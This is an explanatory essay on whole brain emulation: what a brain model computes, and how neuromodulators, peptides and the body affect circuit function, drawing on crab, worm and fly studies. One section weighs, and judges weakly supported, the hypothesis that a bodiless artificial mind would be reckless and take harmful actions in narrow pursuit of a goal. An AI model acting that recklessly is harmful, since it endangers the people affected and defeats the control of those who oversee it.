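# Brain simulation and the roles of body, development and hardware in human motivation and fear

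## Simulation, emulation and the argument in outline

Brain simulation is the use of computer models to reproduce what a nervous system does. Its most ambitious form is whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", in which software copies a particular brain so closely that it behaves much as the brain's owner would. Neuroscientists are probably decades away from doing this for a human being. A common objection is that, even once it is possible, copying the neurons won't be enough, because hormones, organs, surroundings and childhood also shape what people want and fear. A model that reproduced only the signals between neurons might talk like the person and still want different things. Some people also suspect that a mind with no body to lose would be reckless.

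### What a model of a brain computes

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when their sum is large enough, sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down its output fibre. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while the roundworm *C. elegans*, often studied in laboratories, has about 300.

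To simulate such a system, a programmer keeps a set of numbers for each cell and synapse (a voltage, a connection strength) and a rule that updates the numbers in small steps of time. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, put the general form in two short equations:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x is the state of the system, I is the input, and O is the output. The rule f maps the input and current state to the next state, and the rule g maps the state to the output. Computation in this sense is just a mapping from inputs and states to outputs and new states.

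The smell of bread moves a hungry person towards the kitchen but not a full one, because the same input can produce different outputs in different states. Where hunger enters the equations depends on what the model covers. If it covers brain and body together, blood sugar is part of the state x. If it covers only the brain, blood sugar is part of the input I and must be supplied from outside at every step. The equations can include the body either way, but somebody still has to measure or model its values.

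### Simulation and emulation

Suppose a second system has state X and rules F and G. On Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, it *simulates* the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The inner steps then match too, and the likeness does not come from choosing G to make the outputs match.

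If emulation required an exact match, no brain model could pass. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the brain grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's error only has to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then only has to do something the original might well have done. This seems reasonable, but it would not permit a lasting change in what the copy fears, because noise varies a person's behaviour around their usual range without shifting that range.

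*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with a large language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The program may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. This happens because of an information bottleneck. A diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different inner workings are consistent with the same text. The same limit applies to fear. A diary may record that its author hates dogs, and the program can repeat this, but the text is not enough to determine what the author would do on meeting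 a large dog.

Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to reproduce the inner causal steps "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and the choice affects what the model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from crude functional modules down to quantum interactions. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane, ion concentrations and the state of neuromodulation, and level 6 adds concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism. A model could therefore be a good emulation at level 4 without including dopamine. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough.

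The choice of level also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the finer details stop affecting what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, since a logic operation gives the same result whatever the exact currents in the chip. Turbulent water lacks it, because nobody can predict the large eddies without accounting for the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked scale separation.

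What is the least that should count? The team's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), sets out a "minimal brain emulation" in five requirements. The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, meaning a map of which neurons connect to which at the level of synapses;
- distinguish different types of cell;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single spot without branches;
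- run at the timescale of spikes.

(The threshold for "whole brain" is a little unsettled: 90% of neurons in the report, 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website.)

These requirements deliberately leave out neuromodulators, hormones, learning and a body. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the requirements as a minimum, and stress that a model which meets them may still be unfaithful to the animal. They name hormones, neuropeptides and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the things that could prove necessary, and call the matter "a strictly empirical question". A model could therefore qualify as a minimal brain emulation and still lack hunger.

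We can ask three questions about a brain model, and they can have different answers. The first is whether it behaves like the original. The second is whether it is motivated like the original, so that the same things matter to it for the same reasons. The third is whether it feels anything. A model with altered motives may match the person's behaviour in every situation tested and still diverge in the next, so the answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Sandberg and Bostrom rank criteria for success from species-typical behaviour, through behaviour recognisable as one individual's, up to conscious experience and personal identity. They do not examine the highest criteria, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality. The technical literature is therefore mostly about the first question, while the objection from the missing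 body is mostly about the second.

### The argument

Embodiment is the coupling of a brain or a model to a body, real or virtual, through which it senses and acts. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide it in two. External embodiment is dealing with the world: seeing, reaching, walking about. Internal embodiment is keeping track of one's own condition, and in animals it includes interoception (the brain's sensing of heartbeat, breathing, hunger and the like) and homeostasis (keeping temperature, blood sugar and other inner variables within the range that sustains life). Their subject is AI models that handle text and images, and they hold that these have some external embodiment and no internal kind in the biological sense. Joined to the older doubt about uploading, their reasoning gives an argument with five steps:

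1. What people want and fear depends on their bodies, their surroundings and their early experience, as well as on signalling between neurons.
2. A model of the signalling alone leaves those other influences out.
3. The model will therefore differ from the person in motivation and fear, even where much of its behaviour matches.
4. Bodily fear and discomfort hold people back from dangerous acts, and a mind without them lacks that restraint.
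5. Such a mind may therefore be reckless, that is, willing to take harmful or dangerous actions in the narrow pursuit of a goal.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is less secure than it looks, because a model that lacks the body's current signals can still carry the effects of past ones. Someone bitten by a dog at age six has different synapses because of the bite, and a good enough scan will copy those synapses even if the people running it don't know about the bite.

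The fourth step has the least support so far. In UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, a press release on the same research, Kadambi describes the body as "a kind of built-in safety system". Her co-author Marco Iacoboni adds that an AI without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper's own demonstration tested perception, which tells us rather little about caution. The researchers showed AI models a handful of dots arranged like a human figure in motion, which people recognise at once. Several models failed to recognise it, including one that saw a constellation, and even the best failed when the figure was rotated by 20 degrees.

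Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial agents with simulated bodily needs helped one another only when their needs were coupled, so that one agent's bad state also made the other's worse. This supports the idea that internal states can shape social behaviour, but it also suggests that having needs of its own is not enough to make an agent considerate.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 5, because a copy's motivation could differ in any direction. A copy that never feels hunger or pain has lost some reasons for caution and some of the reasons people have for taking risks.

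The best-known reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material. On this view, fear is roughly the state that danger brings on and that speeds the heart, narrows attention and makes escape urgent. Its substrate, the physical stuff that carries out the process, could be living tissue or silicon. A functionalist can therefore accept the first step and deny that it limits simulation. On this account, if a stress hormone matters to fear, it matters because of what raises it and what it does to neurons and organs, so a program variable that rises on the same occasions and has the same effects will do the same job. Kadambi's team concede something close to this. According to UCLA Health, the internal variables they want in AI systems would not need to replicate human biology. The reply needs very little philosophy to cover behaviour, since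 Sandberg and Bostrom don't bring in the assumption that different materials can realise the same mental state until they reach conscious experience. But the reply shows only that a missing influence could be put back, not that anyone has done so or knows it is missing.

### Difficult in practice, impossible in principle

"You can't simulate the body" may mean that the job is too big for anyone to do, or that no computer of any size could do it, and people confuse the two claims.

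The stronger claim is true only if something in the brain or body affects behaviour and no computer can calculate it. People who deny that such a thing exists usually rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine (the standard idealised computer) can compute any function that a physical process can. Sandberg and Bostrom base their case on it, but rightly warn that a computable process may not be feasible to compute. They estimate that a spiking-neuron model of a human brain would need about 10^18 calculations per second, and that following every molecule in the brain would need about 10^43. The molecular model would leave out very little chemistry, but no machine now imaginable could run it.

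The practical difficulties are severe even for small brains. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, said scientists estimated that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains were three to eight years away, and that a human one was a few decades away. Existing worm and fly models are much more limited than full emulations.

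Simulating the body appears to take much less computation than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change no faster than from second to second, while neurons need updating every millisecond or less. They estimate that a full set of simulated muscles would take around a hundred trillion calculations per second, which is trivial next to the brain, and they conclude that the body is not a major bottleneck.

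That conclusion rests on a low standard, however. They distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough of the right signals to function and act, from a "convincing" one that feels like the original, and say early emulations need only the adequate kind. They treat hormone and nutrient models as optional additions for a realistic response to hunger, and suggest that simulating pain from inflammation may be "unnecessary verisimilitude". These omissions are sensible if the aim is just to get an emulation running, but they remove part of what matters if the aim is a copy that wants and fears what the person did. The hard part is knowing which signals the brain needs and what each one does when it arrives, and computing power is probably not the obstacle.

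### Three kinds of artificial mind

How much force the argument has depends on what sort of thing someone proposes to build.

The first case is a copy of a scanned adult brain, which has already developed. The copy inherits whatever childhood did to the wiring, provided that the scan captures it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a scan of preserved tissue would miss whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity or drifting chemicals, so the copy would probably wake with amnesia for very recent events. If the scan stopped at the neck, it would also miss learned control in the spinal cord, and the copy might spend the equivalent of months in rehabilitation, more or less paralysed, while it adapted to a generic replacement. These losses would have little effect on long-standing fears. The copy would still need a continuing supply of the signals that a body used to send, so in this case the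 argument is strongest on the role of the body and weak on development.

The argument applies in full to a brain-like system grown from scratch. Its builders would start with something like an infant's brain, or with general rules for wiring one, and let it learn. They would be aiming for what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which has the full human range of behaviour and learning capacity but no particular person's memories. Because the system has no earlier life to inherit, the builders have to supply every influence in step 1, including the surroundings and the upbringing, and perhaps in the right order. If they leave something out, they have no scan to recover it from.

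AI systems trained on human data are like the diary case, but with millions of diarists. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. Such a system therefore does not emulate anyone, but this is irrelevant because its makers are not trying to. Human writing is full of fear and caution, and a system trained on it can learn those patterns without any of the physiology. Observing its behaviour would show whether it acts cautiously. The result would not apply to a scanned copy, which would include a working model of the circuits that made the original afraid.

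## Why a wiring diagram does not settle what a circuit does

Biologists published a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet used it to build a full emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who is trying to build one, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. The long failure suggests this but doesn't prove it, because modellers may have had enough information and used it badly. Experiments provide better evidence when they keep the wiring the same and change something else, or measure the signals directly and compare them with the wiring.

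### What a connectome leaves out

To map a brain's synapses, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The post *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the resulting map as a large matrix. The entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign to show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

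This leaves out rather a lot:

- The strength of a synapse. Ten contacts probably make a stronger connection than one, but the count does not give the current that each contact passes.
- The delay between a spike in one cell and its effect on the next.
- Ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. The mix of channels decides whether a neuron left to itself stays silent, fires steadily or fires in bursts.
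- Receptors, the proteins that detect a transmitter on the receiving cell. The same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another that has a different receptor.
- Neuromodulators, and how much of each is present at a given moment.
- Glia. The microscope images show these cells, but a map of connections between neurons has no place for them.

Most of these gaps exist because electron microscopy captures very little about which molecules are where, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. It also preserves molecular labels, so future connectomes may include many of the receptors and channels. Neuromodulators are harder to capture, because their levels rise and fall in the living animal and the available sensors detect only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist.

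### A worked example

Most simulations built on a connectome treat each cell as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which obeys one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and V_rest is the value it settles at without input. I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance, so RI is how many millivolts a steady input would eventually add to the voltage. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. Modellers add by hand the rule that when V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back to V_rest.

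A neuron with a resting voltage of −65 mV, a threshold of −50 mV, τ = 20 ms and a steady input of RI = 14 mV never fires. Its voltage climbs towards −65 + 14 = −51 mV and levels off there, 1 mV below the threshold.

Now suppose that a neuromodulator lowers the threshold to −52 mV. The voltage has to rise 13 mV from rest, and solving the equation gives the time this takes:

t = τ ln[RI / (RI − 13)] = 20 × ln(14/1) ≈ 53 ms

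If the neuron needs no recovery time after each spike, it fires about 19 times a second. Its synapses and input have not changed, so its connectome would be the same whether it was silent or active. If the neuron belonged to a circuit that triggers escape, a copy of the circuit with perfect wiring but the wrong threshold would fail to trigger it.

Predicting a circuit's behavior from its wiring diagram is harder in biology than in this example, which changes only one number. Real neuromodulators often act on several kinds of ion channel at once, and on synapses too.

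### One circuit, several rhythms

The best-studied case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm pumps and filters food and runs continuously, and each cycle takes about a second and a half in lobsters. The gastric mill rhythm is slower, runs only some of the time, and moves the teeth inside the stomach. The ganglion keeps working after it is removed from the animal and put in salt water, which makes it unusually easy to experiment on.

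Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University, has studied this circuit for decades. The Society for Neuroscience credits her with helping to show that circuits are not "hard-wired" and that neuromodulators can reconfigure them to produce different outputs. According to *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's effects on movement, dopamine alters every aspect of the pyloric circuit, including several ion currents, synaptic strength, and the part of the nerve fibre where spikes start. Neuromodulation also shifts individual neurons towards one rhythm or the other, so the connections alone do not determine which rhythm a neuron takes part in. Marder's review, *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), calls the connectome a "minimal structure" from which the chemical environment specifies the working circuit.

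*Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* describes how some of these chemicals come from neurons in neighbouring ganglia and others arrive in the blood as hormones. A wide enough connectome would include the nerve fibres that deliver the first group, but no map of neurons contains the hormones. The hormones that matter to human drives pose the same problem on a larger scale. The experimenters also found that moderate doses of modulators acting together made the rhythms of different animals more alike. If this happens in other circuits, a model without modulators may be more sensitive to small errors in its other parameters.

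### Many circuits, one rhythm

So a modeller needs more than the wiring. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how closely everything else has to match to produce the pyloric rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses, made five or six versions of each cell with different ion channels, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero up to the largest that could make any difference. Then they simulated every combination, 20,250,000 in all.

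About 20% of the models produced bursts from the three cells in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters, in which 15 features of the rhythm had to fall within the range of the real animals. Of all the models, 452,516 (2.2%) passed. The successful models had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The seventh was weak in nearly all of them, as it is in real lobsters, which is some reassurance that the model captures something true.

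Conversely, in the same simulations, models with identical synaptic strengths generated very different rhythms when their cells had different ion channels, and in some of them two of the three cells fell silent. Even a connectome with the exact strength of every synapse would not have distinguished these models. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a more recent simulation study of the circuit, found that the rhythm tolerates changes in synaptic strength better than changes in ion channels. That would be a problem for brain mapping if it held generally, because electron microscopy shows synapses best and mostly misses ion channels.

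*Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, disputed the conclusion that real animals vary as much as the models, and questioned whether a database of simulations is the right tool for finding out. This is a fair objection, since the twenty million models show which circuits could work, not which ones lobsters have. Direct measurements have since given a clearer answer. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the important parameters vary two- to six-fold between animals. This is much less than the range in the simulations, but the values are still far from fixed.

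Nearly half a million different models produced the rhythm, which suggests that a brain emulation need not match every part of the original. But almost 98% of the combinations failed, so filling the gaps in a connectome with plausible guesses is unlikely to work. Textbook averages may also fail, because the rhythm depends on how the values combine.

Two integrate-and-fire neurons can also respond identically to upstream input but differently to the same chemical. Neuron A is the modulated cell from before, with a threshold of −52 mV and an input of 14 mV. Neuron B has the original threshold of −50 mV but stronger synapses, which raise its input to 16.15 mV. Both fire 19 times a second. If the input from upstream doubles or falls by a tenth, their firing rates still match exactly, because the rate depends only on the ratio of the input to the distance between rest and threshold, and that ratio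 is the same in both cells. But if a chemical raises both thresholds by 1 mV, neuron A stops firing, while neuron B still fires about 11 times a second.

A tester who varied only the input would have concluded that the two neurons were equivalent. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such hidden differences "cryptic" and notes that a well-chosen disturbance can expose them. In a copied brain, an unfamiliar drug or a severe fright might do so.

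### Temperature

Heat is a convenient way to disturb a circuit because it changes every process in a neuron at once, by different amounts. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10 °C. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) gives Q10 values of 2 to 3 for the opening and closing of most voltage-sensitive ion channels. After a 10 °C rise, a process with a Q10 of 2 runs twice as fast and one with a Q10 of 3 runs three times as fast, so one might expect warm water to disrupt the circuit's timing.

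The crab *Cancer borealis* lives in water that can be colder than 4 °C or warmer than 25 °C. Over a wide range of temperatures, its pyloric rhythm speeds up with warmth, but the cells keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". In one recording at 31 °C, one type of cell stopped firing, another nearly stopped and the third fired continuously. The normal pattern returned when the ganglion cooled to 11 °C. Circuits from different crabs that had behaved alike at lower temperatures crashed in different ways, as one would expect if their parameters had differed all along.

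The crash point also depends on the animal's recent history. In the winter of 2011–2012, the sea where Marder's team collected its crabs was 6 to 8 °C warmer than normal. Ganglia from those crabs kept their rhythm until 36 or 37 °C, hotter than the team had seen before, and crash temperatures fell over the next two years. The careful measurements cover only four ganglia, but crabs that spent weeks in warm laboratory tanks also had higher crash temperatures.

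The rest of the body also helps the circuit cope with heat. At any given high temperature, the rhythm ran faster in a dissected ganglion than in the intact crab, and Marder and colleagues suspect that sensory feedback normally slows it. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* reports that the chewing rhythm became much less robust when experimenters heated the ganglion but not the nerve centres that send it signals.

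Human brains need much less of this tolerance because the body holds their temperature nearly steady. A fever of 2 °C would speed up a process with a Q10 of 2 to 3 by roughly 15 to 25%, which is enough to matter, but fevers are infrequent. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the rates because the model neurons have no physical temperature. Fixing the rates at their values for 37 °C seems a reasonable simplification, although the copy would then never be feverish.

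### Measuring the signals in a worm

The stomach circuit, with about thirty cells, might be a special case. In *C. elegans*, researchers can make the comparison across most of a brain. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron and a calcium-sensitive fluorescent protein showed the activity of every neuron. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched which others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

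Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected. This percentage does not measure the mismatch with the wiring, because most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them and the strict statistical test left many pairs undecided.

To test how well the wiring diagram predicts neural responses, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's network. They based the strength of each connection on synapse counts and inferred whether it was excitatory or inhibitory from the genes each cell expresses. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with the real ones. Pairs of neurons with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more than other pairs. But the simulation's overall R² (a score on which 1 is perfect) was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

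The team also tested whether the mismatch arose only because the connection strengths were wrong. They fitted the strength and sign of each existing connection to the measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. Predicting a connection's sign from its transmitter can also give the wrong answer. The sensory neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases peptides.

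Neuropeptides are small protein fragments that a neuron can release outside its synapses. They drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor, even if no synapse connects that cell to the neuron. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other modulators. The mutants had a smaller share of functional connections, and the remaining ones matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants, which makes these pairs candidates for communication without wiring. Some of the responses came in under a second, as fast as many synaptic signals through the network.

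The experiment has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes made them slow even when free to move, at 0.02 to 0.03 mm per second compared with 0.15 for a normal worm. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong, which would make the wiring look less informative than it is. But some of the discrepancies do not depend on any simulation. A large fraction of neuron pairs with a direct synapse tested as functionally unconnected, and a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, strongly activated cells it has no direct synapse with.

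*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where such wireless links could exist in the worm. It combines laboratory data on which peptides activate which receptors with data on which neurons express the genes for each. The map links two neurons if the first could release a peptide that the second could detect, and if both have fibres in the same nerve bundle or, in a looser version, in the same region of the body.

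| Network in *C. elegans* | Share of possible connections present |
|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines (dopamine and similar modulators) | 2.4% |
| Neuropeptides, same nerve bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

In either version, only 4 to 5% of the pairs linked by peptides also share a chemical synapse. But about two-thirds of the pairs that share a synapse (1,522 of roughly 2,300) may also signal through peptides. Two neurons, known as CAN, have no chemical synapses but still exchange peptide signals with the rest of the worm.

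These links are inferred, and nobody has observed most of them in action. The peptide map shows which cells could communicate, whereas the atlas shows which did so within 30 seconds in a worm that was held still. This difference probably explains much of the gap between a third of all pairs and 53 candidates. The two methods agree at least on the AVD neurons, which the mapping method identifies as a hub of peptide signalling and which appear often among the 53 pairs.

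It is less clear how much of this applies to people. The worm is not unusual, since most neurons in the mouse cortex express several neuropeptides and several receptors for them, and *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* (De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network in a simple freshwater polyp. But a peptide in a worm's head has only a fraction of a millimetre to drift, and Randi and colleagues caution that larger brains may limit how fast and how far these signals travel. In a human brain, peptides may mostly produce slow, local changes of state. They would still matter to motivation, because such slow changes are a large part of what people mean by mood or appetite.

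Randi and colleagues simulated the worm from their measured responses, ignoring the anatomy, and predicted its spontaneous activity better than any model based on wiring did. The measurements already include the effect of every receptor and peptide, so modellers don't have to identify these one by one. But the method doesn't scale to the human brain, where stimulating each of the 86 billion neurons in turn, at one every 30 seconds, would take about 80,000 years. Modellers will have to infer most of a human emulation's parameters from structure and chemistry, and each added detail will require more computation.

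### Electric fields and pressure pulses

Neurons can also influence each other through electric fields, an effect called ephaptic coupling. When many neurons are active together, their currents create a weak field in the surrounding fluid, which slightly shifts the voltage of nearby cells. In slices of rodent brain, fields about as strong as the brain's own typically move a cell's voltage by less than a millivolt, but this shift can alter the timing of the cell's firing.

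The integrate-and-fire equation shows why such a small push would matter only sometimes. The neuron that levelled off 1 mV below its threshold would stay silent with a steady extra 0.5 mV. If its input had been 14.6 mV, the same push would have made it fire about ten times a second. Fields should therefore matter most to cells already close to firing and to large groups of cells active in synchrony.

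Blood flow may also affect when neurons fire. Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the brain's arteries, and some neurons have ion channels that open when the membrane stretches. Recordings from the olfactory bulb of rodents, the part of the brain that first receives smells, indicate that the pulse can affect the timing of spikes there without any signal from the nerves that monitor the heart.

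The evidence that either influence changes behaviour is weak. The experiments mostly measure the timing of spikes, often in slices or partly dissected animals, and a shift in timing does not necessarily change what an animal does. Studies of people are difficult to interpret because a heartbeat affects the brain by several routes at once. If people judged a threat differently at different points in the heartbeat, signals from ordinary sensory nerves alone could explain it, without any effect of pressure inside the skull.

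Both influences would also be fairly simple to add to a simulation. A model that tracks the currents and positions of its neurons has enough information to calculate the fields, and a pressure pulse could be included as another rhythmic input. On present evidence, a modeller who had to choose should add the neuromodulators first.

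## Simulated worms and flies with virtual bodies

The wiring of *C. elegans* predicts the signals in its brain poorly, but several teams have attached wiring-based models to virtual bodies and produced simulated animals that crawl, walk, feed and clean themselves. Either the wiring determines an animal's behaviour better than it determines individual signals, or something else in these models produces the behaviour. Finding out which requires separating what the builders measured in real animals from what they guessed or fitted.

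In an embodied model, the body's sensors drive the sensory neurons, the brain model updates, its output moves the body, and the movement changes what the sensors detect. Engineers call this a closed loop. Modelers have to specify the connections from body to brain and from brain to body, and biologists have measured little about either.

### Two virtual worms

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, was the first well-known attempt to simulate a whole animal. Its volunteers had the worm's wiring diagram, but electrical recordings existed for only a few of its ion channels, so they used values from other species for the rest. The simulated worm could crawl, but as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, signals passed only from the neurons to the body. The worm could not feel the surface it crawled on, follow a smell or learn.

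In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulated neurons move a virtual body, and the movement changes the neurons' sensory input. The model has 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each with a realistic branching shape and up to 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do.

The model's activity comes partly from the wiring and partly from how Zhao's team fitted the model to data. They checked their model cells against electrical recordings from five real neurons and assigned values to the others by functional group. They used an optimiser to adjust the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The correlations between pairs of neurons matched those in the recordings with a mean squared error of 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28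 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Deleting the synapses impaired the simulated worm's forward movement, which shows that this fitted network needs its connections but not that the real wiring specified the behaviour. A better test would be to scramble the wiring, repeat the fitting, and see whether the worm still reached the chemical. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, which may link a third of all pairs of neurons.

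### A fly's brain without a body

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the opposite approach and fitted only one parameter. They modelled 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, as identical integrate-and-fire cells with a resting voltage of −52 mV and a threshold of −45 mV. They used software predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by the fitted parameter, 0.275 mV.

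With these values, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting cell fire. With fewer synapses, several spikes have to arrive close together. The model's neurons therefore differ from one another almost entirely in their connections.

The model has no body. Shiu's team switched on sensory neurons and checked whether the activity reached a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. Turning on the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that the result depends on the real wiring.

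The model also unexpectedly predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding. These neurons respond to low levels of salt, and biologists had suggested that they attract flies. In the model, their effect was weaker than that of bitter taste, which could block the response even to strong sugar. Consistent with the model, when the team used light to activate Ir94e neurons in living flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to dilute sugar but still extended it to concentrated sugar.

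The model also did well on grooming. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited the cell, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Recordings from real flies confirmed the model's result. The second group probably also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has tested this explanation in flies.

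Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the model predicts behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues report 91% overall, for 164 predictions that they could check in real flies. The higher number probably comes from their largest experiment, in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 types produced any movement, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly predicted movement for one other. Of the predictions checked outside this experiment, 84% were correct.

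Some of the failures have likely explanations. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another neuron that suppresses the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Another neuron, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team reduced the activity of a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were silent. Usnea therefore probably depends on signals that the connectome does not include.

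I would expect the approach to work best where it did work, on short paths from a sense organ to a muscle.

 Shiu and colleagues likewise warn that circuits with a lot of neuromodulation or constant background inhibition will be poorly modelled.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described the fly as "a copy of a biological brain" and denied that it was "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

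Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system that connects essentially the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing body simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates the touch neurons on the antennae, and contact with food activates the taste neurons.

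The connection from brain to body is much cruder. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Eon uses a handful of outputs, including two neurons for steering, one for forward speed and MN9 for feeding. These adjust existing controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies' movements. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects movement. The simulated fly also has a model visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

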